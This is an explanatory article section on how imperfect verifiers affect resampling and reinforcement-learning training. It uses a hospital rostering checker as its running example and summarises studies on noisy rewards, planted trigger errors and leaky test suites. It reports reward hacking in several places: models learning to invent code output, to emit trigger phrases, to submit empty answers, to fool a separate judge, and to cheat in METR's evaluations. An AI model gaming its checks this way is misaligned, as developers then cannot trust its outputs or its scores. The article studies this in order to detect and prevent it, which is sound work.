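Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, were the first to clearly measure this ceiling for language models, using programming problems whose unit tests had limited coverage. When wrong programs also pass the tests, a developer can't tell which passing program is correct. This weakens the case for using resampling to get strong results from weak models, which rested on earlier findings that the share of tasks with at least one correct solution keeps rising predictably as the number of samples grows by several orders of magnitude.

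The ceiling is lower still if the model can't do some of the requests. Suppose the model gets 10% of attempts right on half of the hard requests and never succeeds on the other half. On the first attempt, 54% of accepted rosters are correct, as before. But if the hospital samples until something passes, it gets a correct roster for 71% of the requests the model can do and none of the others, or 36% overall. A roster accepted on the thirtieth attempt is correct only 12% of the time, because a long run of rejections suggests that the model can't do the task. The hospital should therefore limit the number of attempts, then pass the request to a person.

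If the judge gives scores, a developer with many samples can also set a stricter threshold. According to later theory that Gupta and Joshi cite, the achievable accuracy then depends on how the judge behaves at its strictest thresholds, where almost no wrong outputs pass, and experiments with few samples can't predict that accuracy. If the judge gives its highest scores to some rare kind of wrong answer, a large enough search will find one.

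### When training with random errors improves the model

Unlike resampling, RLVR changes the model and therefore what it produces. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how bad a verifier can be before training with it does harm. They analysed GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that compares each output with others for the same prompt.

Suppose the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p. On average, correct outputs earn J more reward than wrong ones. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, σ. The subtraction leaves the average gap between correct and wrong outputs at J, and the division changes it to J/σ, where σ = √(a(1−a)) and a is again the acceptance rate.

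Training acts on the log-odds of a correct answer. A small step of size η changes them by about η·p(1−p)·J/σ, because a prompt teaches most when the model gives a mixture of right and wrong answers. A change in the log-odds changes p by p(1−p) times as much, so

change in p per step = η · (J/σ) · p²(1−p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive. If J is above zero, the model improves. If J is zero, it drifts, and if J is negative, it gets worse until it is always wrong. The size of J affects how fast this happens, so a verifier with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one.

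This result assumes that the chance of a verifier error depends only on whether the output is correct, and that errors are independent of one another. It also assumes small training steps, enough samples to average out noise, and a model that sometimes answers the prompt correctly, because training can't reinforce an answer that never appears. Finally, it assumes no penalty for moving away from the original model. Developers often add such a penalty for stability, and p then settles at a level that depends on J.

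The researchers tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping the verdicts of the unit tests. They trained for 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting, and measured accuracy on 594 other problems. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of these.

| TPR | FPR | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
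| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |

The sign of J predicted well whether training raised or lowered accuracy. The theory also predicts that every verifier with a positive J leads to the same final accuracy, but these runs were too short to test that, and the noisy runs ended with lower accuracy than the clean one.

With J at 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The σ in the main equation explains this better than Rad and colleagues' formula for progress late in training. When 12.8% of answers are correct, σ is 0.19 for the verifier with no false positives and 0.44 for the one with no false negatives, so the equation predicts that training starts about 2.3 times as fast with the verifier that has no false positives. Rad and colleagues say the result supports their late-training formula, but that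 formula predicts faster progress for the verifier with no false negatives, which did worse.

The equation describes one prompt at a time, so J can be negative on some prompts even when its average is good. For example, if a ward has a new starter shadowing, a checker that requires exactly two nurses would reject every correct roster and accept some that leave the new starter out, so training on that prompt would reward the omission.

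Learning from other prompts can make up for this. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, making J −1 on those. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without reversed rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although the average J was then 0.4. So training can fail even when the average J is positive and the errors are unrelated to the content of the output.

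### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If a developer knows the verifier's error rates, it can adjust the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, proposed two ways to do this. The backward correction replaces the verdict r, which is 1 or 0, with

corrected reward = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula applied to a single verdict. With the roster checker's rates, the corrected value is 1.12 for an accepted roster and −0.05 for a rejected one. On average, this gives exactly 1 for correct rosters and 0 for wrong ones. A small J makes the corrected values large and noisy.

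The forward correction needs only the TPR. It weights accepted outputs by 1 − TPR and rejected ones by −TPR, which are 0.10 and −0.90 for the roster checker. On average, correct rosters then get a weight of zero and wrong ones get −0.86, which is −J. Training makes wrong rosters less likely, which makes correct ones more likely.

Cai and colleagues estimate the TPR during training by sending a random share of rejected outputs to a small model judge. Suppose the roster checker accepts 298 of 1,000 rosters, and the hospital has 70 of the 702 rejected ones reviewed. If 3 turn out to be correct, about 30 of the 702 are probably correct, and the estimated TPR is 298/328, or 91%. The estimate assumes every accepted output is correct, which is reasonable for a strict mathematics checker but not for a lenient judge.

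The researchers trained four models with a rule-based mathematics checker. The forward correction raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the unadjusted checker. Training with a small model judge as the only source of reward did worse than the unadjusted checker for all four models, and it lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 12.6% before training to 8.7%.

It is less clear why the correction helps. The forward weight is r − TPR, and subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the average direction of training. The backward correction also divides by a constant, which only changes the size of the steps. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) say in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that the method effectively changes the learning rate. GRPO's normalisation would cancel both corrections, so Cai and colleagues insert the corrected values after it. Some of the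 improvement may come from bypassing the normalisation.

In another test, they made false negatives depend on the format of the answer, so that J was 0.75 for some formats and 0.35 for others. Uncorrected training lowered accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, contrary to what the J rule predicts, while training with the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. But in a different study, Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed when the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates.

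### How a loophole spreads

Random errors do limited harm because a wrong output that passes once will probably fail the next time. A program, however, gives the same verdict every time. Suppose the roster checker matches nurses by name, and some rosters spell one nurse's name in two ways. The checker counts her as two people and misses that she works six nights in a row, so every roster that uses this loophole passes.

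On hard requests, say, 5% of rosters are correct and pass 90% of the time, 1% use the loophole and always pass, and the other 94% pass 3% of the time. The FPR is (0.01 + 0.94 × 0.03) / 0.95, or 4%, the same as in the audit. The hospital now repeatedly keeps the accepted rosters and trains the model to imitate them. If the imitation is perfect, each round multiplies the share of each kind of roster by its pass rate, and the shares then rescale to 100%. After k rounds, the ratio of correct, loophole and other wrong rosters is

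0.05 × 0.9ᵏ : 0.01 : 0.94 × 0.03ᵏ

| Rounds | Correct | Loophole | Other wrong | FPR | J | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 94% | 4% | 0.86 | 8% |
| 1 | 54% | 12% | 34% | 28% | 0.62 | 62% |
| 2 | 79% | 19% | 2% | 92% | −0.02 | 91% |
| 5 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 100% | −0.10 | 93% |
| 10 | 64% | 36% | 0% | 100% | −0.10 | 94% |
| 20 | 38% | 62% | 0% | 100% | −0.10 | 96% |

Accuracy peaks after two rounds, just as J turns negative. The sign of J still shows whether accuracy will rise or fall in the next round, but the J of 0.86 measured before training does not predict the sign change. The pass rate, which is what the hospital sees, keeps rising. If every wrong roster had the same 4% chance of passing, 96% of rosters would be correct after two rounds and more than 99% after three.

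The loophole takes over because rosters that use it pass the checker more often than correct ones do. If they passed only 80% of the time, the loophole would die out. Fixing false negatives can also limit the damage from false positives. If the hospital removed the checker's false negatives, correct rosters would stay five times as common as loophole ones, and the loophole would level off at 17%.

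The first audit could easily have missed the loophole. A random sample of 100 wrong rosters has about a 35% chance of containing none that use it. If the sample did contain one, it would be one of about four false positives, and nothing would mark it as more dangerous than the others.

### Training with planted errors

Egashira and colleagues tested how structured errors affect real training runs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps to add and subtract lists of decimal numbers, a task with known answers, and planted errors in a perfect checker. Some errors were random, while others depended on a feature of the output, such as whether it contained a particular word. The table shows accuracy on new questions.

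| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
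| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed training, as in Rad and colleagues' theory. When the checker rejected a particular format, the models learned to avoid it. Even a checker that rejected every English answer only delayed Qwen, which learned to reply in Chinese.

The two trigger words had different effects because each went with a different way of answering. A model can start with "Certainly!" and still do the sum properly, so rewarding the word does little direct harm. But once nearly every output passes, right and wrong answers almost always earn the same reward, and the model stops improving. Rewarding "python" taught the models to write code for the sum and then make up its output, because they couldn't run it.

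To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues calculated each trigger's conditional advantage. They scored outputs with the true checker, normalised the scores within each group as in training, and averaged them over the outputs that contained the trigger. A negative value means outputs with the trigger are worse than average. They trained OLMo once for each of about 60 three-word phrases. Common phrases with a negative value led to collapse, and phrases with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative value did little harm, because the model stopped using them before it could exploit them.

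For example, the phrase "reason step by" had a value of −0.13 and appeared in 12.8% of outputs before training. When the checker accepted any output containing it, the model began repeating the prompt, and accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" had almost the same value, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of outputs before training. When the checker accepted that phrase instead, accuracy rose to 89%.

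A verifier with a lower overall error rate can even produce less accurate models. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer gave a lower initial FPR than accepting them on both sides, but the models ended up less accurate. The researchers suggest that the one-sided rule taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

Using a perfect checker for one step in ten allowed runs that would otherwise have plateaued to keep improving, though with a delay. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it every other step. Each step used 256 outputs, so even one step in ten over a 500-step run would require 12,800 labels, far more than the hospital's managers could provide.

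These results held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. But the researchers invented the errors, and most were unusually easy to exploit. A trigger that worked only half the time did little harm, and an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it never learned to exploit that error.

### Training with a leaky test suite

Errors in real verifiers may be harder to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied tests that developers already use for training. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and many wrong programs pass them. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main analyses and the criteria for success before collecting the data.

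Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems for 400 steps, with five random seeds per condition. The two conditions differed only in whether programs were rewarded for passing the original tests or the extra tests. Zhang then scored both sets of models with extended tests on 292 other problems.

The models trained with the original tests earned 8.4 points more reward during training. On the new problems, they did 0.2 points worse, with a 90% interval from 0.7 points worse to 0.4 points better. Zhang had decided in advance that a loss under 1.5 points would count as small. The result is good evidence against a large effect, but training added only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so there was little improvement for bad rewards to reduce.

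False positives didn't grow either. They made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, nor did they grow in a longer run of 800 steps. Zhang classified all 2,821 false positives and found that about 48% were truly wrong programs (interval 36% to 61%). In the rest, the fault lay elsewhere, for example in extra tests that rejected correct code or used invalid inputs. An earlier classification put the share of truly wrong programs at 69%, but the share fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests. A stricter verifier is therefore a poor substitute for an oracle when measuring false positives.

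The wrong programs don't seem to have shared a trick that the model could learn. For the problem with the most persistent false positives, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. The rewards did sometimes favour wrong code, since in about 12% of the groups where any program passed, every passing program was a false positive. But unlike the word "Certainly", which worked on every question, a bug in one problem's solution probably doesn't help a program pass another problem's tests.

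Before training, a check that took little compute predicted which problems would produce false positives. For each problem, Zhang sampled 16 programs from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives during training. The prediction also held for two other small models. Gupta and Joshi note that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false positives.

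Zhang also looked for harm from the original tests on the 47 new MBPP problems where those tests were leaky. Models trained with the original tests scored 1.6 points lower on these problems, but Zhang chose this comparison after seeing the data, and the difference didn't clearly appear with the other two models.

### How far verifier accuracy predicts training results

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the harm an error does depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. Real judges have such errors. In one study, researchers trained a model against a judge that tended to accept standard opening phrases, and 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, training against a judge that answered yes or no collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers.

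Several studies in the survey found that training with a more accurate verifier didn't produce a much better model, or even produced a worse one. One specialised answer checker classified answers far more accurately than a rule-based checker, but using it for rewards raised the trained model's accuracy by only 0.8 points. A checklist judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard benchmark, but training with it produced better models. A reward model that had resisted one kind of deliberate attack still had weaknesses that a model exploited during training.

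Large differences in accuracy still matter. In one study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate made it better. The hospital should probably use accuracy to discard bad verifiers, then look for loopholes in the good ones rather than choose between them on a difference of a few points.

The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Several of the main results rest on one random seed or one pair of model and judge. Qwen models can also improve for reasons largely unrelated to the verifier. Random rewards, with a J of zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Researchers disagree about why, and one explanation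 is that the model had already seen many of the test problems. The survey found no studies that used flawed verifiers to train agents for long tasks.

### Auditing again during training

The hospital can't list every loophole in advance, so it must keep checking the rosters its model produces. At each checkpoint, the managers should label a fresh random sample of accepted rosters, where they will find loopholes much faster than in a random sample of all rosters. In the earlier example, a random sample of 150 hard rosters before training would contain one or two that use the loophole. After two rounds of training, a sample of 50 accepted rosters would contain about 11, and the managers could see that they all had the same fault.

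The share of these rosters that are correct is the checker's current precision, but precision also rises when the model improves. In the example, it rose from 54% before training to 79% after one round, even though the FPR rose from 4% to 28%. The managers should therefore record any faults in each roster and watch for those that become more common. If they also label some rejected rosters, the hospital can re-estimate the TPR, the FPR and J.

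Labelling 50 rosters after each of ten rounds would take 500 labels, more than the first audit. A second verifier can help the hospital decide when to label more rosters. It might be a checker that another person wrote, or a judge based on a different company's model. The hospital runs it on the same rosters but never uses its verdicts as rewards. If the training checker accepts more and more rosters while the second verifier doesn't, the model has probably found a loophole.

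Agreement between the two verifiers is less informative, because the same loophole can fool both. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, models trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict also learned to fool a separate judge that the researchers had intended as the ground truth. Using the second verifier's scores to choose between checkpoints also creates a selection effect, so the final choice needs fresh labels from the managers.

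The hospital should decide before training what would make it stop, because the rising pass rate will make it tempting to continue. A rule based only on precision may react slowly. If the hospital stops when fewer than 35 of 50 accepted rosters are correct, a check in the example would trigger the rule only about 27% of the time after five rounds and about 87% of the time after ten. A rule to stop and investigate when three or more wrong rosters share a fault would almost certainly be triggered after two rounds. It would cause some false alarms, but investigating them does much less harm than training on a loophole.

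The managers also need to agree in advance how to label a roster that exploits a flaw in the checker, because such a choice can greatly change the results. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

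If the rule stops the training, the hospital can go back to a checkpoint from before the fault spread and repair the checker, for example by making it match nurses by staff number. The hospital should also run the repaired checker on the rosters already used for training, remove the ones that now fail, and have the managers label new rosters before training resumes.
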